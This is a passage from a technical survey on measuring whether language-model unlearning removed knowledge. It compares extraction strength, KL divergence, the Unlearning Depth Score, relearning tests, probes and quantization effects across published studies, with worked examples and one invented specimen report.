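Before mixing, plain gradient ascent scores zero on the forget set, the best possible result, but has the worst score on the retain set. Mixing restores its retention but also brings back nearly all the forgotten content, so the zero came almost entirely from general damage to the model. With NPO, mixing restores much of the retention and the forget score hardly rises, which suggests that NPO's changes were more specific to the forgotten authors.

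NPO and gradient ascent with a KL term look about equally good on the original wording, but they differ on paraphrased versions. There, gradient ascent with a KL term had a forget score of 0.152 and NPO 0.278, compared with 0.413 for the base model.

The mixed model for plain gradient ascent kept 94% of the base model's score, while the one for NPO kept only 87%, below the stated target of 90%. This unequal retention favours NPO, but the gap between 0.703 for plain gradient ascent and 0.110 for NPO is wide enough that it would probably remain if retention were matched more closely. With only 1% of the authors to forget, however, the order reversed, at 0.133 for plain gradient ascent and 0.254 for NPO.

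Wang and colleagues also report that the ranking stays the same for other retention targets, but their figures contradict this. At a target of 60%, plain gradient ascent does better, with a forget score of 0.158 against 0.281 for NPO. But the comparison isn't fair, because NPO had kept 78% of its retention at that target and gradient ascent 57%. NPO without any mixing already kept 60%, with a forget score of 0.089. If those figures come from the same run, the search should have stopped there, and NPO would have scored better than gradient ascent. A tester who uses this procedure should report the retention each model actually reached, along with the target.

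Retain KL could replace retain ES as the target. It would detect changes that leave the top token in place, which ES does not. It also responds differently to α. Close to the base model, KL grows roughly with the square of α, so halving α cuts KL to about a quarter but moves the log-probability of the forgotten text only about halfway back to its base-model value. The choice of measure may therefore affect how much forgetting remains after mixing.

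Mixing produces a new model, so if the developer intends to deploy the original unlearned model, the tester still has to report that model's scores without mixing. Alternatively, the tester can vary each method's own setting for the balance between forgetting and retaining, and plot the two scores as a curve. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) does this and compares methods by the area under the curve. It draws one curve for the wording used in training and another for paraphrases used in neither fine-tuning nor unlearning. The curves show the whole trade-off, but each point requires another unlearning run, whereas mixing needs only one.

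### KL as both penalty and grade

Many unlearning methods optimize the same quantity that the tester measures. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) adds KL(original ‖ updated) on retain text to its loss and calls this the standard choice. Singh and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the same role, with KL as an alternative. A low KL on the retain text used in training then shows mainly that the training worked as intended. Such a method will tend to have a lower KL on that text than one that protects retained knowledge by other means, even if users would see no difference.

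The KL penalty can limit drift only on the texts it is computed on, although *Unlearning What Matters* states that it directly bounds drift on the retain data. The model's predictions on other texts may still change. Wang and colleagues measured retention on 400 TOFU questions that they had kept out of the unlearning. For gradient ascent with a KL term, ES on these questions fell from 0.828 to 0.199 before mixing, despite the penalty on other retain questions. They don't report KL on the penalised questions, so it isn't clear whether the penalty limited drift there but not on the new questions, or was too weak to limit it on either.

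The remedy is to split the retain text into three parts before unlearning: one for the penalty, one for choosing settings (including α), and one for the final measurement. The last part should include kinds of text absent from the other two, as well as different items. Every method Peleg and colleagues tested looked worse at both forgetting and retaining when they replaced an older set of questions with their own, broader one. It also makes sense to separately score the retained items that most resemble the forget set, as Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues do, because damage is likely to appear in them first.

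Comparing KL on the penalised text with KL on held-out text shows how far the protection extends. Reporting KL in both directions also helps, because a method has an advantage when it is graded on the direction it trained on.

High KL on forget text is also not independent evidence of forgetting, because gradient ascent, NPO and related methods train the model to move away from its old predictions on that text.

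A sharp rise in KL during training is still a useful warning. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) plots KL for 20 unlearning targets. It stayed low for most but rose sharply for a few, and the models for those few performed worse than the rest. A developer can use such a curve to stop a bad run early, but a flat curve doesn't prove that the run went well.

### A specimen report

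The following report uses invented results for a small model with a retrained reference.

**Content and models.** The forget set contains 200 facts about ten residents of Aldermoor and 200 passages of 50 tokens from articles about them. The developer used NPO with a KL penalty on retain text to unlearn this set. The retrained reference model was trained the same way but without the articles.

**Extraction settings.** The tester computed the exact probability of sampling each passage at temperature 1, without top-k or top-p. For facts, the tester sampled 64 answers per question at the same temperature. A judge model marked the answers, and the tester used a hand check of 200 of them to correct for its errors. The indirect questions are of a kind not used in the unlearning.

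**KL settings.** All values are KL(base ‖ other model) over the full vocabulary, in nats per token, with both models in 32-bit precision. Two runs of the base model differed by less than 0.001.

| Measurement | Base | Unlearned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, average sampling probability | 0.62 | 0.03 | below 10^−10 |
| Facts, direct questions, one answer | 81% | 9% | 6% |
| Facts, indirect questions, one answer | 74% | 31% | 8% |
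| Facts, any question, 64 answers | 96% | 58% | 27% |
| Retain questions answered correctly | 88% | 84% | 87% |
| KL, forget passages | 0 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| KL, retain text in the penalty | 0 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| KL, held-out retain text | 0 | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| KL, articles about other residents | 0 | 0.190 | 0.060 |
| KL, unrelated prose | 0 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

The fall in the passages' average probability from 0.62 to 0.03 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.030 nats per token. The measured value of 1.4 is well above this, so the two results are consistent.

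The model has largely stopped reciting the passages, but it still holds many of the facts. It answers 31% of indirect questions correctly (95% interval 22 to 40%, from a bootstrap over residents), compared with 8% for the retrained reference. About a third of what the base model learned from the articles is therefore still available through these questions. From the direct questions alone, removal would have seemed almost complete.

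On held-out retain text, the model has changed about as much as retraining would change it. The much lower KL on the penalised text doesn't count as evidence because it results from the training. On articles about other residents, KL is three times that of the retrained reference, so the damage is concentrated near the forgotten subject.

The developer can't yet describe the facts as removed. The next run should include indirect questions in the unlearning data and articles about other residents in the penalty. The tester will need a new kind of question and new articles to judge that run.

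## Testing the measurements on models whose knowledge is known

A score such as extraction strength (ES) is useful only if it is high for models that hold the content to be forgotten and low for models that don't. With most unlearned models, nobody knows in advance whether the model still holds that content. Researchers therefore test the scores on models whose training data they control, or they disturb a model and check whether its score still makes sense. Three studies have done this for text models, all on TOFU. In all three, ES was the most reliable of the scores based on a model's output, but only the earliest study included KL divergence.

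### Scores before and after an attack

Wang and colleagues compared perplexity, ROUGE-L, exact memorization (EM), ES and KL divergence from the original model. They unlearned 1%, 5% and 10% of TOFU from Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B with four methods: gradient ascent, gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, NPO, and training the model to answer "I don't know". They scored the resulting models before and after four kinds of attack.

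- Jailbreaking puts the question in a prompt that discourages refusal, for example by starting the answer with a claim to know it.
- Probing reads the answer from the model's middle layers with a linear decoder trained for that purpose.
- Relearning trains the model on the forget set for one epoch.
- Token noising leaves the model unchanged and replaces 5% of the tokens in the true answer with random ones.

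For each score and attack, they computed the Pearson correlation between the score's values before and after the attack. Relearning and probing lowered the correlations most. ES had the highest correlations under both, clearly above EM and perplexity, while the three were about equal under the other two attacks. ROUGE-L did worst under relearning. Under probing, the correlation for perplexity on retained questions was negative.

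KL behaved much like perplexity. Wang and colleagues attribute this to both measures depending on the output probabilities. We would expect the similarity on memorised text, because the base model gives nearly all the probability to the true token, so both measures mostly track how that token's probability changes. The retained TOFU questions were also memorised, so we can conclude little from this result about KL on ordinary prose, where many tokens are plausible at each position.

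The test depends on an attack changing how a model behaves without changing what it knows. A score that measures knowledge should then rank the models in the same order before and after the attack. Relearning doesn't meet this condition because it puts the knowledge back, and Wang and colleagues consider jailbreaking and probing better tests. ES, EM and perplexity performed almost equally under jailbreaking, so the main evidence for ES comes from probing. But the decoders used for probing were trained on all of TOFU, including the forget set, so they may have learned some of the answers themselves.

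A change in ranking can also be correct. Suppose two unlearned models both have an ES of 0.1, but one has lost the facts and the other has only learned to refuse. A good jailbreak raises only the second model's score. The new scores describe the models better, yet the correlation falls. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate a fault in the metric from a fault in the unlearning method, so they pool many models to reduce the problem.

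A high correlation also doesn't show that a score measures knowledge. The share of gibberish in a model's answers would probably stay similar under most prompt changes, but it can't distinguish a fluent model that knows the facts from a fluent model that doesn't. The correlation can even stay high when the ranking changes. Suppose three models score 0.00, 0.02 and 0.04 before an attack and three others score 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74. If the attack reverses the order within each group, the correlation is still 0.996, because the gap between the groups is much larger than the differences within them. A pool that mixes collapsed models with barely changed ones may well produce scores like these.

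### Thirty models with the facts and thirty without

Dorna and colleagues tested the measurements on models whose knowledge was known. They trained 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the 180 TOFU authors to be retained. Half of the models also learned the facts about the other 20 authors, in one of three forms. The other half received either a substitute for those facts or no additional training data.

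| Models that learned the facts | Models that did not |
|---|---|
| The original questions and answers | No further data |
| The same questions with paraphrased answers | The same questions with wrong answers |
| Biographies of the 20 authors | Biographies of real celebrities |

Training on each dataset with five learning rates and two training lengths gave 30 models per group. The variety makes the test harder. A model trained on wrong answers has learned the style of a TOFU answer without the facts, so a score that depends on familiar phrasing will be too high. A model trained on biographies has learned the facts but has never been trained on the question format.

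Dorna and colleagues call a score faithful if it separates the two groups. They measure this by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. ROUGE reached 0.79, so about 190 of the 900 possible pairs were in the wrong order, compared with about 70 for ES, which reached 0.92.

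However, neither group contains an unlearned model. The AUC shows that ES distinguishes models that learned the facts from models that never did, but not that it can detect facts that unlearning has hidden. A model trained to refuse could have an ES near zero and still retain all the facts.

A second test, robustness, is meant to cover this case. It uses about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. Storing a model's weights at 4-bit precision can't add knowledge, so if the score rises afterwards, the first score was probably too low. Relearning does add knowledge, but a model that has lost the facts should pick them up no faster than one that never had them. The two robustness scores are:

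Q = min(score before quantization / score after, 1)

R = min(gain of the retrained reference / gain of the unlearned model, 1)

If one epoch on the forget set raises ES by 0.3 in the retrained reference and by 0.5 in the unlearned model, R is 0.6. (The text of the paper labels "before" and "after" the other way round. Code that followed those labels for Q would penalise falls and ignore rises.)

Before computing robustness, Dorna and colleagues drop every model that lost more than 20% of its general usefulness. They also drop models that the metric under test doesn't classify as unlearned at the cut-off that best separates the two groups of 30. They therefore test each metric on a different selection of models, and some selections may be easier than others.

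ES had the highest overall score of the twelve metrics, at 0.85. This score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness. EM was second with 0.80. ROUGE was stable under quantization, at 0.93, but scored only 0.48 under relearning, because many models with a low ROUGE score recovered the facts much faster than the retrained reference learned them. ES scored 0.68 under relearning, so a model with a low ES can also recover the facts quickly.

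KL was not among the twelve metrics. Dorna and colleagues' summary of the earlier study lists only probability, ROUGE, ES and EM.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) follows OpenUnlearning in combining the four top-ranked knowledge metrics into one memorisation score. The score is the harmonic mean of 1 − ES, 1 − EM and the corresponding values for two probability-based metrics. The paper treats a higher score as better, which rewards over-forgetting. In OpenUnlearning's own results, gradient ascent with retain training scored 0.97, while the retrained reference scored only 0.31.

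When Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods by a combined score for memorisation and usefulness, gradient ascent with retain training came first, at 0.87. When they added a privacy score that measures closeness to the retrained reference, it came last, at 0.009. Even a metric that passes both tests needs a baseline score for comparison.

### Twenty metrics and a stricter formula

In May 2026, Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the comparison with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models. They object that the robustness formulas above penalise only one kind of error. If ROUGE falls only because quantization made the model write worse, the formula for Q still gives full marks. Their versions penalise changes in both directions:

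Q = 1 − |after − before| / (|after| + |before|)

R = 1 − |gain of unlearned − gain of retrained| / (|gain of unlearned| + |gain of retrained|)

If a score falls from 0.25 to 0.10 after quantization, the old formula gives a Q of 1 and the new one gives 0.57. Like the old formula, the new one uses relative changes, so it exaggerates differences near zero. If ES falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the new Q is only 0.67, even though a difference that small means almost nothing.

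The table compares the two studies. Truth Ratio is the probability of a correct paraphrase divided by the combined probability of that paraphrase and a wrong answer. The membership test uses the model's loss on a text to guess whether the model was trained on it. The measurements in the last two rows use the model's internal activations.

| Metric | Faithfulness, Dorna and colleagues | Robustness, Dorna and colleagues | Faithfulness, Lee, Kim and Jo | Robustness, Lee, Kim and Jo |
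|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.891 | 0.859 |
| EM | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.817 | 0.750 |
| Probability of the true answer | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.816 | 0.757 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.947 | 0.379 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.722 | 0.333 |
| Membership test (loss) | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.902 | 0.668 |
| Logit Lens | – | – | 0.927 | 0.879 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | – | – | 0.971 | 0.932 |

Truth Ratio fell from third of 12 metrics to sixteenth of 20, mainly because it scored low under relearning. The two studies used different unlearned models, so the new formula may not explain all of the change. ES remained the best of the metrics that use only the model's output.

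Small differences in the faithfulness columns mean little. EM scored 0.90 in one study and 0.817 in the other, although both used the same design for the two groups of 30 models. By a standard formula, an AUC near 0.89 from two groups of 30 has a standard error of about 0.04 even if all the models are independent. These models are not independent, because each group covers only three datasets and many of its models differ only in how long they trained.

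### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee, Kim and Jo's own metric, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), came first on both tests. It copies the unlearned model's internal activations into the base model partway through a calculation, a technique called activation patching, and measures whether the base model can still produce a fact from them. UDS needs the base model, the unlearned model and a retrained reference, all with the same architecture.

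1. Mark the tokens in each answer that state the fact. Run the base model on the question and true answer under teacher forcing, and record the log-probability of each marked token.
2. Run the retrained reference on the same text. At one layer, copy its activations into the base model at the positions that predict the marked tokens, and let the base model's remaining layers finish the calculation.
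3. Record how far the average log-probability of the marked tokens falls. A large fall means that the base model holds something about the fact at this layer that the retrained reference lacks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, and keep the layers where the fall exceeds 0.05 nats.
5. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations in place of the retrained reference's.
6. At each kept layer, divide the fall caused by the unlearned model by the fall caused by the retrained reference. Set negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1.
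7. Average these ratios over the kept layers, weighting each layer by the fall from step 3. Then average over all the facts.

A UDS of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the retrained reference. A high UDS is therefore good, unlike a high ES on the forget set. The cut-off that best separates models with and without the facts is 0.77.

The next table shows part of the calculation for one TOFU answer, "historical fiction", and a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. The last column comes from Logit Lens, which uses the base model's output layer to convert each layer's activations into token probabilities, skipping the layers in between.

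| Layer | Fall, retrained reference | Fall, unlearned model | Ratio in UDS | Ratio in Logit Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

For these five layers, the weighted average is (0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436) / 4.249, or 0.203. Including the layers in between gives a UDS of 0.209, so most of the fact is still there. Logit Lens gives 0.801, which would mean the fact was largely erased. Lee, Kim and Jo explain that unlearning had shifted the activations into a form that the later layers can still decode but the output layer can't decode directly. The two methods agree at layer 15 because no layers come after it.

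A metric based on a model's internals can still be unreliable. Centered kernel alignment, which measures the overall similarity between two models' activations, ranked last of the 20 metrics because unlearning can rearrange activations without removing knowledge.

Lee, Kim and Jo also checked UDS on models retrained without only some of the 20 authors. When a 1B model had never seen 10% of the forget set, its UDS was 0.153, and at 50% it was 0.496. The 8B model gave 0.101 and 0.455. These results are close to proportional, which is good evidence that the scale means something. (The score of 1.000 at 100% is no evidence, because that model is the retrained reference itself.)

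Part of UDS's lead over ES may come from scoring only the tokens that state the fact, while ES scores the whole answer. Restricting ES to the same tokens might close some of the gap. Logit Lens, which also uses those tokens, came second. UDS also uses a retrained model as a reference, which ES does not.

A low UDS is weaker evidence than it seems that knowledge survived unlearning. Patching replaces activations only at the positions where the model predicts the answer, so the base model's later layers can still use its own activations for the question. If the activations patched in from the unlearned model don't favor any answer, the base model may still produce the fact. The retrained reference only partly controls for this, because its activations may instead strongly favor a wrong answer, which would be harder for the base model to override. UDS could then underestimate how much knowledge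 unlearning removed.

At the other end of the scale, UDS can't distinguish clean removal of knowledge from destruction of the model. Activations from a model that prints "of of of" would probably also disrupt the base model's prediction, and step 6 caps the ratio at 1. Lee, Kim and Jo therefore advise reading UDS together with a measure of general usefulness.

Scores for single facts can show where a method fails. One model trained on "I don't know" answers had a UDS of 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other kind of question, including those about names and titles. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" acts as a denial of "yes" but has no connection to a person's name. The retrained reference may also often be able to guess "yes". The fall in step 3 would then be small, and dividing by it would make the ratio unreliable.

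Without a retrained reference, the tester can skip steps 2 to 4 and average the falls caused by the unlearned model over all layers. Ranking the 150 models by this average gave a correlation of 0.994 with the full UDS ranking. The average is enough to choose between methods, but it has no fixed maximum, so it can't show whether a fact is gone.

### Beyond TOFU

All three studies used models with at most about 7 billion parameters for their main comparisons, and short facts about invented authors that the models had learned through fine-tuning. Knowledge from pretraining comes from many documents with different wordings, and models may store it differently. Testing the metrics on such knowledge is also much harder, because training 30 models that lack a real field of knowledge, such as biosecurity, would be expensive. None of the studies tested the metrics on long passages, so the evidence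 for ES doesn't extend to copyright cases, where the exact wording of a whole page may matter.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the rankings carry over to other models. It applied the same two tests to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes both images and text, on the MLLMU benchmark. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure word overlap, ranked highest of 13 metrics. ROUGE-L scored 0.964 under relearning, compared with 0.48 in OpenUnlearning. The study didn't include ES, so it provides no evidence for or against that metric's high ranking.

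The Jensen–Shannon distance was the closest to KL of Chen and colleagues' metrics. It ranked second in faithfulness (0.934) but second from last in robustness (0.689). This suggests that divergence measures can separate models with and without the facts but become less dependable once someone compresses or retrains the model, although the evidence is indirect for token-level KL.

The only direct evidence about KL comes from Wang and colleagues' correlations, which used the original model as the reference. They excluded metrics that need a retrained model, so KL from a retrained reference remains untested. KL from the base model on forget text would probably do poorly in a test of faithfulness. Models that learned the facts from biographies and models that never learned them would both predict the original answers quite differently from the base model, so both would have a high KL. Dorna and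 colleagues have released the 60 models, so checking this would take little work.

None of these studies tested KL on retain text as a measure of damage, although that is its main use alongside extraction. Such a test could use the same design, comparing models with harmless differences, such as those retrained with new random seeds, to models that had lost a known part of the retain set. The AUC would measure how often KL is higher for a damaged model than for an undamaged one. Repeating the test on models that had lost less of the retain set would show how much damage KL can miss.

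## Knowledge that both measurements can miss

Extraction tests and token-level KL both measure only a model's current outputs. A model can pass both and still hold content that a classifier can detect in its internal activations, or that returns after a little more training or when the weights are stored at lower precision. KL is least likely to reveal this content in a model trained directly to match a retrained reference.

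### Matching a model that never learned

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that imitates a retrained reference has also lost what the reference never learned. In the first setting, the content to forget was Korean. The base model had 100 million parameters and learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The retrained reference, which the paper calls an oracle, had the same architecture and learned only from the English. In the second setting, the models had 300 million parameters and the content to forget was multiplication and division. The base model learned all four arithmetic operations, and the reference learned only addition and subtraction.

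They then used distillation, training the base model to minimise its KL divergence from the reference. The training text included the Korean documents or the multiplication and division problems, so the model learned to match the reference on the forget set too. As a control, they trained a randomly initialised model in the same way. In both settings, the KL divergence fell towards zero for both models. Both would presumably have passed an extraction test too, because they behaved almost exactly like a model with no knowledge of the forget set.

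Finally, Lee and colleagues trained the two imitators and the reference on the forget set for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and took the best score that any rate reached at each step. The imitator that started from the base model learned Korean, and multiplication and division, much faster than the reference at every learning rate. The imitator that started from random weights learned at about the same pace as the reference.

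The most likely explanation for the difference is that the former base model's weights still held much of what it had learned. Exposure to the Korean text during distillation can't explain it, because the random imitator had seen the same text. Small leftover differences in output are also an unlikely explanation, since both imitators had a KL near zero.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. It chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and its logit for the right one is a × b. In the unlearned version, a is 0 and b is still 5. In the never-trained version, a is 0 and b is 0.1. Both versions have a logit of 0 and give the right answer a probability of 50%, so the KL between them is zero. One training step on the right answer, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises a by 0.1 × 0.5 × b. The logit becomes 0.05 × b², which is 1.25 for the unlearned version and 0.0005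 for the never-trained one. The unlearned version now gives the right answer a probability of 78%, while the never-trained version stays at about 50%. KL misses this difference because it compares only the current predictions, and relearning depends on how the predictions respond when the weights change.

The experiment used small models and broad skills, so it doesn't establish how strong the effect would be for a single fact in a large model. It does show that a low KL from a retrained reference, even on the forget text, doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

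A very high KL from the base model doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either. When Lee and colleagues applied gradient ascent with retain training to the Korean model, its loss on Korean rose from 3.5 nats per token to more than 30 at every learning rate they tried, but the model still relearned Korean quickly. Distilling the unlearned model into a randomly initialised one slowed relearning considerably, in some cases almost to the pace of the reference.

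### Relearning tests

A relearning test would detect the imitating model, but the extra training can teach a model the content as well as reveal what it had kept. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on a small part of the MUSE news articles and then scored them on the forget set. SAM in the table is a variant of NPO designed to resist relearning. PARS is their own method, which penalises the model for whatever a trained decoder can recover from its internal activations.

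| Model | Wording, before | Wording, after | Facts, before | Facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

After relearning, the models unlearned with GradDiff and SimNPO reproduced the articles' wording better than the base model had before any unlearning, so at least part of their rise must be new learning. The NPO model's rise from 0.3 to 41.5 could be recovery, new learning or both. Applying the same fine-tuning to a model that had never seen the articles would separate the two, but the comparison doesn't include such a model.

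PARS did best, though by less than the paper claims. According to the text, its scores after relearning were 61% lower than SAM's on wording and 19% lower on facts. The figures in the table give 35% and 10%.

An experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) shows how easily a test without a control can mislead. Rupa and Andy taught a four-layer model a secret sentence, edited different parts of the network to remove it, and counted how many training steps on the secret it took to bring its probability above 90%. The edited models took one to three steps. They conclude that a secret which returns in one step was never removed. But they list two steps for the unedited model, which could already recite the secret, so differences of a step or two can't mean much. A model that had never seen the secret might also have learned it within a few steps.

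The second test avoids this problem by fine-tuning on background text that doesn't contain the secret, so the training can't teach it. Over 50 steps, the edited model's probability for the secret stayed below 0.0026, and a randomly initialised model's stayed below 0.016. However, such a test may miss knowledge that would only come back after training on text more closely related to the secret.

A relearning test can combine the strengths of these designs:

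1. Split the forget set into a part for training and a part for scoring. Keep related items together, since a model that relearns one fact about Captain Varga may be able to guess others.
2. Give the unlearned model and the retrained reference exactly the same training. Without a retrained reference, teach the unlearned model new facts of the same type and compare how fast it learns them.
3. Try several learning rates and take the best result for each model, including the control. A single rate may be too low to bring anything out or high enough to ruin the model.
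4. Report the whole curve, because a gap that is obvious after ten steps may have closed after 500.

Suppose the unlearned model answers 60% of the questions in the scoring part after 20 steps, and the retrained reference answers 45%. Only the 15-point difference is evidence of remaining knowledge. Even that may be slightly too high if the unlearned model has kept a general skill that the reference lacks, such as formatting the answers.

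### What hidden states reveal

Information can be present in a model's middle layer without affecting the output, and then neither extraction tests nor KL divergence will detect it. A tester can look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something about a text from a layer's activations (hidden states).

Rupa and Andy repeated the imitation experiment on a small scale and used a probe to examine the result. Their model had memorised nine sequences. They trained the probe to tell memorised sequences from similar ones the model hadn't memorised, and tested it on a sequence left out of the probe's training, so it had to recognise a general sign of memorisation rather than a particular text. They distilled the model towards a teacher that had seen the same openings with a different random continuation each time, so the teacher had no fixed continuation to memorise.

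After the distillation, the student's probability of reciting a memorised sequence fell from 0.98 to 0.000026, and its perplexity on other text hardly changed. But the probe's accuracy was still 0.922, compared with 1.000 before the distillation and at most 0.661 for the teacher. This agrees with the Korean result, and the test involved no relearning.

It's less clear what the 0.922 means for someone who wants a text removed. The probe shows that the model once memorised something like this sequence, but it doesn't recover the words. When Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction from one layer of Pythia-70M, the probe's advantage at that layer fell sharply, yet the model still reproduced its memorised texts, with a loss of at most 0.116 nats per token. The signal the probe detects is therefore largely separate from whatever produces the text, and could remain after the text is gone.

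An untrained network can also produce much of the signal. On Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy measured how much better the probe recognised memorised texts than it distinguished between two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. This advantage averaged 0.323 across the layers of the trained model and 0.188 across those of a copy with random weights. The two models differed clearly only in the deeper layers. In the last layer, the advantage was 0.241 for the trained model and −0.042 for the random copy.

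Probe accuracy can also mislead when it falls below chance. After one unlearning method that trains against a probe, a new probe got every sequence wrong, so reversing its answers would get every sequence right. An accuracy of zero therefore isn't evidence of complete erasure. To account for this, Rupa and Andy report the larger of the accuracy and 1 minus the accuracy. With seven sequences, a probe that guesses at random averages 0.656 on this measure, so the baseline has to come from the same calculation with shuffled labels.

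#### Information about membership

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych measured how much of this kind of information remains in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026). They trained one probe on the base model's last hidden layer and another on the unlearned model's, each to predict whether a text belonged to the forget set, a yes-or-no label that contains one bit of information when the odds are even. They split the information about this label in the base model's hidden states into a part that the unlearned model shares, which they call residual knowledge, and a part that it has lost. To estimate the shared part, they require the two probes to agree and measure how well the probes can still predict the label.

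The table gives their results in bits for an 8B Llama model on TOFU. The last column is the sum of the other two.

| Method | Lost | Still shared | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| GradDiff | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

A retrained model, a control that many probe studies lack, shared only 0.002 bits of information with the base model. Even RMU left 40 times as much. Residual knowledge correlated with the success of fine-tuning attacks at 0.60 to 0.71 across three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership test.

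In the paper's equations, the lost and shared parts add up to the total information in the base model's hidden states. Every method started from the same base model, so the sums should be equal, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89, which casts doubt on the exact values. An error of that size could explain the differences between methods with similar values, but the difference between gradient ascent and the retrained model is too large to be explained this way.

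Goel and colleagues also measure whether a text was in the forget set, not what the model remembers of its content. Their probe could show that a sentence about Captain Varga was in the forget set without showing that she fed the gulls. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example if the forget set contains patients' records, but a publisher would care more about the text.

#### Decoding the content

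For each layer of an unlearned model, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a copy of the model's output layer to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested on the other 20%. One of the questions about the news articles was which year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models unlearned with NPO, SAM and SimNPO all gave wrong years, but for each model, the copy trained on a layer near the end produced the correct year, 2005.

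On the biology questions from WMDP, the method that looks best can depend on the test. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31.2%, versus 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. It also did well under earlier probes that only picked an option. But the decoder recovered substantial content from the RMU model when it had to write out the answer. Goel and colleagues' low figure for RMU doesn't contradict this, because they measured membership and used a different benchmark.

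These results have the same weakness as the relearning figures, because Reisizadeh and colleagues didn't train the same decoder on a model that had never learned the content. If the split puts some questions about a TOFU author in the training set and others in the test set, the decoder trains on some answers about that author and can use them to guess the rest.

The paper also presents a theorem to support the claim that clean outputs can coexist with informative hidden states. The underlying idea is sound, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A hidden state can therefore vary in any direction that the output layer converts into an equal shift for all tokens, without changing the output. The theorem then compares the information about the answer in the output, measured given the question, with the information in the hidden state, measured without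 the question. If each question has only one right answer, the question already determines the answer, so the first quantity is zero even for a model that answers every question correctly. The second can be high for any model that can tell the questions apart. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much an unlearned model still knows.

Tests that don't train the model, such as the Unlearning Depth Score described earlier, can't teach it the answers. Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, used a simpler test of this kind for secrets such as email addresses. They apply Logit Lens at every layer and find the rank of each secret token. A token ranked r scores r/k if r is less than k, and 1 otherwise, with k set to 100. An attacker needs every token of the secret, so each layer takes the highest token score, that of the best-hidden token. A single layer that reveals the secret is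 enough, so the final score is the lowest across layers. If a secret's two tokens rank 4th and 60th at one middle layer and below 100th everywhere else, the score is 0.6.

Guessable tokens, such as a common email provider's name, rank high in any model, so this score also needs comparison with a model never trained on the data to be forgotten. The score can also miss a fact that only the later layers can decode, as Logit Lens did in Lee, Kim and Jo's example.

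### Knowledge that returns at lower precision

Developers often quantize a model before release, rounding its weights to a small number of allowed values. Rupa and Andy cite earlier work in which quantization alone reversed unlearning.

Rounding can undo unlearning because the changes to the weights can be very small. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moved a weight from 0.22 to 0.24. Both round to 0.2, so this change disappears. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.24 to 0.26, rounding increases the change from 0.02 to 0.1, because the two values round to 0.2 and 0.3. Whether the knowledge returns depends on the combined effect over millions of weights, so the tester has to measure the model's knowledge after rounding.

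Extraction and KL miss this only because testers usually run them on the full-precision model. Testers can catch it by repeating both measurements on every version the developer plans to release. For public weights, they also need to test the common 8-bit and 4-bit formats, since users will create those themselves. KL is particularly informative here. If the quantized unlearned model has almost no KL from the quantized base model on the forget text, rounding has undone the unlearning.

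Unlike relearning, quantization can't teach the model the content, but it can still mislead in smaller ways. Rounding changes some answers at random, and a few will become correct by chance, so the tester should also quantize the retrained reference and count only the rise in score beyond the reference's own rise. Rounding can also hide a recovery by lowering word-overlap scores, as it did for many of Lee, Kim and Jo's models.

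### Comparing the model before and after

In every case so far, the unlearned model keeps something that a retrained model would lack. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that removed text can leak even when the developer retrains without the forget set. Someone with access to both the original and retrained models can recover more of that text than someone with only the original.

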